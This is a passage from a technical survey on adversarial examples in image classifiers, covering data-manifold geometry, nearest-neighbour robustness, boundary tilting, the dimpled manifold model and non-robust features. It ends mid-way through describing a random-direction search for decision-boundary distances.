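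The theorem compares the guarantees for the two learners. With too few training points, a network that is correct inside the balls may also be correct everywhere else, but the model does not guarantee it.

### How much of the tube the balls fill

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell gave a second argument, based on volume, against relying on balls. A d-dimensional ball of radius ε has volume V_d · εᵈ, where V_d = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) and Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. The balls around n training points fill at most n times this volume, and less if they overlap.

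For the volume of the tube, attach to every point of the manifold a ball of radius ε that extends only in the d − k normal directions. If the manifold is flat, these balls together have volume V_(d−k) · ε^(d−k) · vol(M), where vol(M) is the manifold's own k-dimensional volume (its area, if k = 2). Dividing one volume by the other gives

share of the tube filled ≤ n · (V_d / V_(d−k)) · εᵏ / vol(M)

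The ratio V_d / V_(d−k) shrinks roughly like (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), so for any fixed number of training points, the share approaches zero as the codimension grows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the same bound for curved manifolds when ε is at most the distance to the medial axis. Where a surface is saddle-shaped, its tube can be slightly smaller than the formula assumes, but this correction also shrinks as the codimension grows.

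If the training points form a square grid on a two-dimensional plane, the centre of each square is the point farthest from them, so a δ-cover has a spacing of √2 · δ and one training point for every 2δ² of area. Since V_d / V_(d−2) = 2π/d, the bound on the share when ε = δ is (2π/d) · δ²/(2δ²) = π/d.

Based on the same volumes, completely covering the tube of radius 1 around a 20 × 20 plane would take at least 200d/π balls of radius 1.

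| d | Largest possible share filled by the grid's balls | Balls needed to fill the tube |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | at least 640 |
| 100 | 3.1% | at least 6,400 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.40% | at least 50,000 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.10% | at least 196,000 |

The grid has 225 points whatever the dimension. Adding more points on the plane could never completely cover the tube, because a point at height 1 is within distance 1 of only one point on the plane, the one directly below it. To cover the whole tube, some of the balls would need centres off the plane, where there are no data.

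Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that high accuracy inside the balls implies little about accuracy in the tube. They compared this with a 2018 statistical result by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, who proved that in a simple model with Gaussian data, robustness can require on the order of √d times as many samples as ordinary accuracy does. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

The volume argument overstates the problem. In high dimensions, almost all of a tube's volume is in a thin layer at its outer edge, and this is the part that the balls miss. With a denser grid of δ = 0.25 and balls still of radius 1, the balls fill at most 1.6% of the tube of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Yet by Pythagoras's theorem they contain every point within √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.968 of the plane, so a ball learner with this training set would resist every perturbation up to 0.968, whatever the dimension. The conditions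 on δ are therefore a better guide than volume to how much data a learner needs.

### Tests on circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested networks on two artificial datasets that let them raise the codimension while keeping the manifolds densely sampled. They used a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained it 20 times for each setting and averaged the results. They attacked the networks with FGSM and BIM in the ℓ2 norm.

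The first dataset, CIRCLES, consists of two concentric circles in a plane, with radii 1 and 3. The reach is again 1. Each circle had 1,000 random points for training and another 1,000 for testing. Placing the same plane in a higher-dimensional space raised the codimension, with every added coordinate equal to zero. These coordinates contain no information about the class, but the networks' robustness fell steadily as more were added. This happened with two optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent.

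A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the same adversarial examples correctly in every codimension. This alone is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks had targeted the networks, but the theorem supports it here. With 1,000 random points on the larger circle, the biggest gap between neighbours is typically about 0.14, so δ is about 0.07 and the theorem guarantees that nearest neighbour is correct up to an ε of about 0.96.

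The other dataset, PLANES, uses the two parallel planes from the theorem with k = 2 and sides of length 20. The training points lie at the corners of a square grid and the test points at the centres of the squares, as far as possible from the training data. The coarsest grid is a 1-cover with 450 points in total. This time Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained the networks adversarially, using PGD with ε = 1, but they still found adversarial examples with ε below 1. The perturbations needed shrank as the codimension grew. Nearest neighbour made no errors at any ε or codimension they tested.

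Repeating the adversarial training on denser grids (a 0.5-cover of 1,682 points and a 0.25-cover of 6,498 points) improved robustness in low codimension. In high codimension the gain was small, and even with 6,498 training points the networks were less robust than nearest neighbour with 450.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't account for this result, although they presented it as the sample inefficiency that the theorem predicts. For k = 2, the ball learner needs at most four times as many points as nearest neighbour, whereas the densest grid had 14 times as many as the coarsest. With the densest grid, a ball learner would also resist perturbations up to 0.968 in every codimension, as calculated above. The trained networks did not, so they probably made errors inside the balls, where, in the model, adversarial training always succeeds.

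An appendix to the same paper suggests why. In a network trained adversarially on a two-dimensional version of PLANES, the gradient of the loss was almost zero around the data. PGD perturbations drifted sideways and stopped closer to the plane where they had started. FGSM and BIM, which use only the gradient's direction, not its size, got close to the decision axis. The networks had evidently learned to resist the attack used in training, which left them open to others.

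The networks did better outside the balls than the model assumes. In the coarsest grid, each test point is exactly 1 away from the nearest training points, so any perturbation straight off the plane leaves every ball. The ball learner guarantees nothing there, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) reported that PGD-trained networks on this grid had 94% accuracy in codimension 10 and 87% in codimension 500, averaged over all the perturbation sizes tested. Real networks don't behave arbitrarily away from their training points, and a bound that allows them to do so can greatly overstate how much data they need.

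The layout of PLANES also favours nearest neighbour. The training points form identical grids on the two planes, directly opposite each other, so the nearest-neighbour boundary lies midway between the planes. If the points were in the worst positions, a 1-cover would guarantee correct labels only up to ε = 0.75.

### Nearest neighbour on handwritten digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, using adversarial images made by running BIM in the ℓ∞ norm against an ordinary network and against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Nearest neighbour was much more accurate than the ordinary network and about as accurate as the adversarially trained one up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in that network's training. At ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour still labelled 78% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained network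 labelled none correctly.

These images were again adversarial examples for the networks, so the comparison shows that the networks and nearest neighbour make different errors, but it reveals little about how robust nearest neighbour is. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore built an attack against nearest neighbour. The attack repeatedly finds the training images closest to the current image, then moves the image away from those of the correct class and towards the others. The resulting images fooled nearest neighbour but not the adversarially trained network.

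They argued that the result partly counted in nearest neighbour's favour, because some of the altered digits had begun to look like the new class. They wrote that most people would call one of them an 8, but the adversarially trained network labelled it a 0 with 91% confidence. If a perturbation has changed the digit, a classifier that keeps the old label is wrong. However, the paper shows only four such images, too few to establish how often this happens.

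Later work replaced this improvised attack with an exact one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed how to compute r*, the nearest boundary distance, for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Take an input x and a training point sⱼ with a different label. The shortest perturbation r that carries x into the cell of sⱼ must satisfy

‖x + r − sⱼ‖² ≤ ‖x + r − sᵢ‖² for every training point sᵢ with the correct label

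Expanding the squares cancels the ‖x + r‖² terms, so each condition becomes a linear inequality in r. For each point sⱼ, finding the shortest r is then a convex problem that standard methods solve exactly, and r* is the shortest of these solutions. For a ReLU network, however, finding the shortest perturbation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

For any given digit, MNIST has about 54,000 training images of other digits, and each one poses a separate problem in the search for the shortest perturbation. Wang, Liu and colleagues started with the closest images and used a quick lower bound to discard those that could not give a shorter perturbation, which left an average of 2.5 problems per test image. The mean ℓ2 value of r* over 100 test images was 1.49. Moving each test image straight towards a nearby training image of another class gave 1.85, so tests that use this shortcut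 overestimate robustness.

The table shows percentage accuracy on two datasets of 28 × 28 images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The neural network is small and was not adversarially trained.

| Dataset and classifier | Unaltered images | Under ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | 98.9 | 18.3 |
| MNIST, nearest neighbour | 96.6 | 72.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 90.6 | 18.2 |
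| Fashion-MNIST, nearest neighbour | 76.5 | 21.8 |

Nearest neighbour is much more robust than the ordinary network on MNIST, but only slightly more robust on Fashion-MNIST, where it is also far less accurate on unaltered images. In the tests by Schott and colleagues described earlier, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Nearest neighbour's accuracy fell to 73% at ε = 0.1. The two seemed about equally robust up to ε = 0.3 earlier because nearest neighbour was tested on attacks that weren't designed for it.

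One can define robustness so that a nearest-neighbour classifier does best. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* proposes an attacker who must stay both within ε of a data point and inside that point's Voronoi cell, and shows that no classifier is more robust to this attacker on the training data than nearest neighbour. But a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each cell a single label, so the result is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't cover new images.

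### When labels are uncertain

The guarantee for nearest neighbour assumes that each point of the manifold has one correct label. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied the case where the same input can have either of two labels, each with some probability. They proved that the robustness of nearest neighbour then shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

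More training data improves robustness when the labels are certain, but reduces it when some are wrong. Suppose that 1% of the training labels in some region are wrong at random. Any input in the Voronoi cell of a mislabelled point gets the wrong label. As the training set grows, so does the number of mislabelled points, and the distance from a typical input to the nearest adversarial example shrinks towards zero. Ordinary accuracy hardly falls, because the mislabelled points' cells occupy only about 1% of the region.

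A common remedy for noisy labels is to take a majority vote among the q nearest training points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri showed that no fixed q makes this method robust. In a large enough training set, any input will have a spot nearby where the q nearest points all have one label, and another where they all have the other. If q instead grows at least as fast as √(d · n · log n), where d is the number of input dimensions and n the number of training points, the robustness of nearest neighbour approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always chooses the more probable label. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, this expression is about 41,000, ignoring the constant factor, so each vote would include most of the dataset. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri considered such values too high to use, and left open whether a smaller q would be enough.

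It is also hard to measure how much a moderate q helps, because the number of regions that share the same q nearest neighbours grows roughly as nᵠ. For distinguishing 0s from 8s, Wang, Liu and colleagues placed the mean r* between 2.27 and 2.49 for one neighbour and between 2.18 and 3.79 for nine, so nine neighbours might be much better than one or slightly worse. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) developed a search that works outwards from the input through these regions.

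Another remedy is to remove some of the training points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri kept the points whose labels clearly agreed with those of nearby points, then removed as few of the others as possible so that no two remaining points with different labels were close together. On two datasets with few dimensions, the resulting classifier was more robust than ordinary nearest neighbour at every attack size. When distinguishing 1s from 7s with 2,000 images in 784 dimensions, it did slightly worse than ordinary nearest neighbour against small perturbations but better against large ones.

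Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, simplified the method by removing the fewest points that would leave all differently labelled points at least a chosen distance apart. They tested the result with an exact attack like that of Wang, Liu and colleagues. On nine two-class datasets, pruning multiplied the average distance to the nearest adversarial example by between 1.2 and 4.7. Adversarial training, which added perturbed copies of the training points to the dataset, made nearest neighbour less robust on eight of the nine, probably because some of the copies landed close to points of the other class. Yang and colleagues had compressed the image datasets to 25 dimensions, so the results may not carry over to full-sized images.

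### Covering a high-dimensional manifold

Even with perfect labels, a δ-cover of a high-dimensional manifold requires an enormous number of points. On a k-dimensional plane with sides of length 20, a grid with spacing 2/√k is a 1-cover and has about (10√k)ᵏ points. That is roughly 200 points per plane for k = 2 and about 10³³ for k = 20. Other arrangements need fewer points than a grid in 20 dimensions, but comparing volumes shows that any 1-cover needs at least 4 × 10²⁷.

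These numbers depend heavily on how large the manifold is compared with the distance between classes. If the sides had length 2, the same as the gap between the planes, the grid would need only about 10¹³ points, which is still 200 million times the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. Those images would not be enough to put one at each corner of a 20-dimensional cube, which has 1,048,576 corners.

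The factor of 18,000 between the two learners therefore matters little in practice for natural images, since neither could have nearly enough data. The exponential dependence on k is also a problem for nearest neighbour itself. According to Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, Amsaleg and colleagues had already shown that attacks on nearest neighbour become more effective as the data's intrinsic dimension rises.

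A learner can manage with fewer labelled training points if it already has an accurate classifier to build on. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, randomly divide the data into small regions and give each region the label that the existing classifier most often assigns to data there. An input far from the edge of its region then keeps its label under small perturbations. The method needs more samples from the same source to estimate these majorities, but they can be unlabelled. It also requires the classes to be much farther apart than ε, by a factor that grows in proportion to the dimension. They showed that this can be the dimension of the data manifold instead of the much larger dimension of the input space.

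Nearest neighbour is inaccurate on natural images even without an attack, because it compares them pixel by pixel. Two photographs of the same cat in different positions can be farther apart than photographs of a cat and a truck against similar backgrounds. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not claim that nearest neighbour is a better model than a neural network, and noted that it makes too many errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images to be comparable.

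## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, a neural network has no fixed rule for labelling inputs off the data manifold, so training may leave its behaviour there largely to chance. Many researchers think adversarial perturbations exploit this. Supporting their claim requires evidence that perturbations point off the manifold and that the network is vulnerable in those directions because the data do not vary along them.

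### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) worked out the argument for linear classifiers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. For example, suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a two-dimensional space, with one class at x₁ ≤ −1 and the other at x₁ ≥ 1. A linear classifier takes the sign of w · x, where w = (cos θ, sin θ), and its boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to w. The score of a data point (x₁, 0) is x₁ cos θ, which has the same sign as x₁ for every tilt θ below 90°, so all these classifiers label the data perfectly.

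However, the distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary is cos θ, which is 1 when the boundary is vertical, 0.17 at a tilt of 80° and 0.017 at 89°. At 89°, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is almost perpendicular to the axis. An attacker restricted to the axis would still have to move the point a distance of 1. The tilt cannot be detected from the training or test points.

Real data vary at least slightly in every direction, but the argument still holds when the variation in some directions is small. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

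They also found such tilts in support vector machines trained to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. They measured the angle between w and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4° with strong regularisation (a penalty that favours simple solutions) and 83° with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest between these two settings, so the extreme tilt came with overfitting.

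High dimension alone did not make these classifiers more vulnerable. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of test images grew from 4.6 to 31, which is about the same change per pixel. They also built a dataset of 100 × 100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an image could cross its boundary only if the right half turned grey, a clearly visible change. But when they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and removed the regularisation, the boundary tilted far enough to fit every training image, and barely visible perturbations fooled the classifier.

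### Weights that training never changes

In a neural network, a tilt can arise without overfitting. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with h hidden units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(wᵢ · x, 0)

where the sign of N(x) gives the label. Training adjusts the weight vectors wᵢ, while each uᵢ keeps its initial value of 1/√h or −1/√h.

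For each training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x. If all the training data lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, every update to wᵢ lies in that subspace too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. Under standard initialisation, this perpendicular part has an average squared length of (d − k)/d, which is close to 1 when k is much smaller than d. It affects the output only when a perturbation moves the input out of the subspace.

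Melamed and colleagues proved that at an input in the subspace with a active hidden units (those where wᵢ · x is at least zero), the gradient of N in the normal directions almost certainly has length at least

√( a(d − k) / (2hd) )

If half the units are active and k is much smaller than d, this is about 0.5. A large gradient does not guarantee that the label changes nearby, so they also proved that a perturbation of length at most

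8√2 · |N(x)| · (h/b) · √( d/(d − k) )

changes it with high probability, where b is the number of active units that push the output towards the other label. The perturbation is a signed sum of the leftover parts of the weights, so the same direction works for every input in the subspace, apart from its sign and length.

The second theorem does not cover networks of realistic size. It requires d − k to be at least 32(h − 1) · log(h²d), which for CIFAR-10 allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof. The constants are also large. With |N(x)| = 1 and b equal to a quarter of the units, the guaranteed perturbation has a length of about 45, compared with √3,072, or about 55, for an image with values of typical size 1. The theorem shows how the distance scales with dimension, but not that the perturbation would be invisible.

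The mechanism also suggests two remedies: smaller initial weights, and an ℓ2 penalty that shrinks the leftover off-subspace parts of the weights at every training step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. The distance to the boundary grew in directions off the subspace and hardly changed within it, so high codimension does not necessarily make a network fragile.

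Natural images lie only approximately in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so training still changes the weights slightly in those directions.

### The gap between data dimension and input dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that leftover weights are not the main cause. If training continues long enough, the weights of a two-layer ReLU network approach a solution in which every weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. If the data lie in a subspace, these weight vectors lie in it too. In their simulations, smaller initial weights and an ℓ2 penalty improved robustness only slightly.

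In their own model, the data form N clusters, each close to a flat k-dimensional piece of the input space. The pieces are parallel, but each cluster has its own random shift with variance τ² per coordinate. The network learns these shifts, so its weights have a component perpendicular to the pieces even at convergence.

Haldar and colleagues proved upper bounds on the smallest perturbations that change the label, both along the pieces and perpendicular to them. The table gives the bounds up to constant factors, where g = d − k is the codimension.

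| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Off the manifold | k / √(N g τ²) | k √log(2g) / (g τ) |
| On the manifold | √( k / (N(2 + τ²)) ) | (√k + τ √log(2k)) / (2 + τ²) |

Their assumptions limit τ² to the order of k/d. At that size, the off-manifold ℓ2 bound becomes √(k/N) · √(d/(d − k)). For k = 20, the second factor is 2.2 at d = 25, 1.1 at d = 100 and 1.003 at d = 3,072. A larger gap between d and k therefore lowers the ℓ2 bound at first but makes almost no difference beyond about 100 dimensions. The on-manifold bound is then of the same order, √(k/N).

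The ℓ∞ bound off the manifold does fall to zero as the gap grows, while the bound on the manifold levels off. This is mostly because a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length changes each value less when it is spread over more values. Haldar and colleagues note that multiplying the ℓ∞ sizes by √d restores the ℓ2 pattern. More input dimensions therefore make a perturbation easier to hide without reducing its ℓ2 length much.

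Another assumption limits the theorem to data far more complex than images are estimated to be. Even with two clusters, g τ² must exceed about 2,900, and since g τ² is at most of order k, k must be much larger than 20. The simulations still showed the predicted trends with k = 100.

Tests on real images also linked lower robustness to a larger gap between the input dimension d and the dimension of the data. Haldar and colleagues added a grey border to MNIST digits, which raises d without adding information or changing the distances between images. The networks became less robust in ℓ2 as the border widened, and then robustness levelled off. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Robustness in ℓ∞ fell as resolution rose, although the estimated dimension of the data stayed near 30. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers had not become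 less robust when the digits were enlarged, so the effect seems to depend on the classifier as well as on the gap.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that a deep network's decision boundary forms in two phases. In a short first phase, called clinging, the boundary moves very close to the image manifold and runs alongside it. In a longer second phase, it develops shallow dimples that bend it to the correct side of each group of training images. The paper compares the boundary to a thin sheet of metal that training hammers into shape. Pushing the sheet slightly above one image and slightly below the next takes less bending than forming a wall between the classes.

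If this is right, a cat image can be close to the boundary without being close to any image of another class. The shortest perturbation goes through the sheet rather than towards the other class, so it looks like noise. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which requires sharper bends and could explain why the training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in small networks trained on points along a line in the plane or on a flat surface in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard deep network. This distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further.

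The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence for the model, because a boundary that crossed the manifold at many places could give the same curve of average distance. The distance was also already small before training began. Even in the small examples, the boundary does not always cling to the data. When Melamed and colleagues later repeated this kind of experiment with smaller initial weights or an ℓ2 penalty, the boundary was almost perpendicular to the data.

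### Comparing perturbations with random directions

Several groups have measured whether perturbations point off the manifold, but in high codimension almost every direction does. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between FGSM perturbations and the normal space on CIRCLES, a dataset of two concentric circles. They gave no figures for random directions, but these are easy to calculate. A unit vector lies within 10° of the normal space if its component tangent to the circle is shorter than sin 10°, or about 0.17.

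| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations are clearly more aligned with the normal directions than random directions are. At codimension 100 there is little difference, and at 500 the perturbations are within 10° of the normal directions less often than random directions are.

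Even the clear results do not show that the boundary is badly placed, because the shortest path from either circle to the best possible boundary, the decision axis, runs along a radius and so is exactly normal to the circle. At codimension 1, a normal perturbation points towards or away from the other class. A more informative test would measure how much of each perturbation lies in the added coordinates, which are zero for all the data.

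Shamir and colleagues compared PGD perturbations with random directions. They approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image of d numbers into a short code of k numbers and then reconstructs it. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. This ratio is about √(d/k) for random directions, and a higher ratio means that the perturbation points off the manifold more than a random direction would.

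| Dataset | k | Ratio, random directions | Ratio, PGD perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the adversarial perturbations had a smaller component along the data manifold than random directions did, and the difference was slight. On MNIST, the perturbations' component along the manifold was almost twice as long as for random directions.

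Shamir and colleagues also found that the on-manifold part accounted for 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in class scores on the three datasets. They took this as a sign that the networks mainly use off-manifold directions. But if a network is roughly linear near an image and the perturbation follows its gradient, each part's share of the change is proportional to its squared length. In that case, the ratios in the table would give on-manifold shares of about 7%, 3% and 3%.

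One experiment restricted the attack by projecting every PGD step either onto the approximated manifold or off it. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that changed the label.

| Dataset | Unrestricted | Off the manifold | On the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 |

Preventing adversarial perturbations from moving along the manifold barely lengthened them, but restricting them to the manifold made them 3.6 to 6.2 times as long. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the on-manifold perturbations also made visual sense. One added a loop to a 7 to make a 9, and another reshaped an aeroplane's wings to look like a bird's.

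Dimension alone could explain most of the difference in length. If the boundary is nearly flat near the image, an attack restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long as an unrestricted one, or 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times as long on the three datasets. Attacks along the manifold therefore needed perturbations about as long as those expected in a random subspace of the same dimension, and shorter ones on MNIST.

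This supports a weaker version of the off-manifold claim. Per direction, the networks are about as sensitive off the manifold as on it. If a network did not respond to changes irrelevant to natural images, almost all of its sensitivity would be along the manifold, and restricting an attack to the manifold would hardly increase the size of the perturbation needed. Training evidently does not remove the sensitivity to off-manifold changes, and because there are at least 20 times as many off-manifold directions as on-manifold ones, together they account for most of the vulnerability.

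### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found such examples in an artificial dataset of concentric spheres. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele then looked for them in images. To know the manifold exactly, they made a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold consists of all the images these transformations can produce.

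They first attacked networks with ordinary PGD and looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. A random perturbation would have done the same, since the transformations have only six parameters while the images have 784 pixels.

For the on-manifold attack, Stutz and colleagues changed the parameters of the transformation instead of the pixels. If dec(z) is the image produced by parameters z, the attack looks for

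max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )

Every image the attack tries belongs to the dataset. For EMNIST (a larger collection of handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and photographs of faces, a separate generative network trained on each class served as the decoder. These attacks also succeeded, though much less easily than ordinary ones.

As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, in step with the fall in ordinary test error, but the success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker finds by searching.

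This is better evidence for the off-manifold claim than the angles are, because it shows that more data correct errors on the manifold but not other errors. One weakness is that the PGD attack used ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, which reduced an ordinary MNIST network to 0% accuracy in the tests by Schott and colleagues described earlier. When an attack nearly always succeeds, its success rate cannot show much improvement in robustness. But Stutz and colleagues reached the same conclusion on the face photographs when they measured the average size of the perturbation instead.

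Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on on-manifold adversarial examples. This raised accuracy on unaltered images, most of all on FONTS, where the manifold was known exactly, when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative networks were less accurate. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on FONTS, but using 1.5 to 2 times as much training data made up for the loss. They inferred that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict.

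### Non-robust features

A rival account holds that adversarial perturbations alter patterns in the data that help to predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain such patterns, which they called "non-robust features" because small perturbations can reverse them. People do not notice these patterns, but on this view a network that uses them is making good use of its training data.

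Shamir and colleagues describe a version of their main experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole. The first step is to train a network on correctly labelled images. The next is to use that network to turn every cat image into an adversarial example for guacamole and every guacamole image into one for cat. The last is to train a second network on only these altered images, each with the label that the first network gives it. To a person, every label in this training set is wrong. Yet the second network classifies many unaltered test images correctly, which suggests that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real cats and guacamole.

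Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole, and each perturbation moves an image 2ε across the boundary. The perturbed cats, now labelled guacamole, lie 2ε below their original positions. If the second network's boundary passes ε above them, it is again ε below the original cats, so the second network labels those cats correctly.

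The explanation holds only if the second network's boundary stays that close to the altered images. A flat boundary halfway between the lowered cats and the raised guacamole would fit the new training set equally well, but it would pass through the original images, so the second network would label them no better than by guessing.

Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. This cannot be strictly right, because an image's position along a direction in which the data do not vary cannot help predict its label. Directions in which the data vary slightly could fit both accounts, and CIFAR-10 has many of them. According to figures from Melamed and colleagues, the 2,856 directions with the least variance have on average about 1/250 of the variance of the other 216.

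The model of Haldar and colleagues also mixes the two. Its random shifts are perpendicular to the clusters, but they differ between clusters and so help to predict the label. The off-manifold attack in their theorem moves an input against the shifts of its own class and towards those of the other class. Haldar and colleagues call such attacks "unnatural", but a network that uses the shifts has learned a real regularity in its training data.

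The transfer of adversarial examples between networks favours the account based on features. Perturbations that exploit leftover random weights should rarely fool a second network, because these weights differ between networks, whereas patterns in the data are the same for every network trained on them. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their model leaves open, and suggest that the shared shape of the image manifold may explain it.

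### Locating the manifold of natural images

For photographs, all these tests depend on an estimate of the manifold, and even estimates of its dimension differ. For CIFAR-10, Haldar and colleagues obtained 9 with one standard method and 32 with another, while Shamir and colleagues used 128 in their autoencoder for just two classes. The choice affects the conclusions, because the ratio expected for random directions on CIFAR-10 would be 12.4 with k = 20, instead of 4.9 with k = 128.

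The autoencoders' reconstruction errors were also larger than the adversarial perturbations. Shamir and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction of 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the adversarial examples were 1.01, 0.30 and 0.149 from the original images. The distance to the reconstruction, which lies on the estimated manifold, was therefore 26 times the distance to the adversarial example for CIFAR-10 and 260 times for ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues took only the manifold's local directions from the autoencoder and applied them at the original image, which assumes that the directions are the same there as at the reconstruction.

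The errors may also favour the off-manifold view. Shamir and colleagues note that image compression works mainly by discarding fine detail. Real photographs differ in fine texture, which a network may use to recognise objects. If the autoencoder cannot reproduce that texture, a perturbation that changes it counts as off the manifold even when natural images vary in the same way. Generative networks can make the opposite error and produce images that no camera would take. Most of the "on-manifold" faces that Stutz and colleagues generated were not very realistic.

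Defences that project inputs onto the manifold before classifying them face the same difficulty. Even a perfect method would require choosing how thick the manifold is. For CIFAR-10, the rounding error of up to 0.11 mentioned earlier is more than a third of the average distance to an adversarial example. At such small distances, the manifold of natural photographs may have no sharp edge.

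## Measuring boundary distance by searching in random directions

Measuring the distance to a decision boundary in a given direction does not require locating the data manifold. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured this distance in hundreds of random directions from each image. They wanted to know whether the surroundings of an adversarial example differ from those of an unaltered image, and whether a detector could use the difference.

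### The search procedure

The search starts from an input x and a trained network f:

1. Draw a set of random directions v₁, v₂, …, all of unit length and perpendicular to one another.
2. Along each direction vᵢ, compute the label of x + s·vᵢ, x + 2s·vᵢ, x + 3s·vᵢ and so on, where s is a fixed step size.
3. Stop at the first point whose label differs from f(x).
4. Record how far that point is from x, which estimates the directional distance, and record its label, which is the neighbouring class in that direction.

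He et al. measured distance as the root mean square (RMS) change per pixel value, which is the ℓ2 length divided by √d. The last column of the table gives their step sizes as ℓ2 lengths for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Directions | Step (RMS) | Step (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784, searched both ways | 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000, searched one way | 2 on a 0-to-255 scale | 0.43 |

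On MNIST, 784 perpendicular directions span the whole input space, and searching both ways along each one gives 1,568 distances per image. The 1,000 directions for CIFAR-10 span about a third of its 3,072 dimensions.

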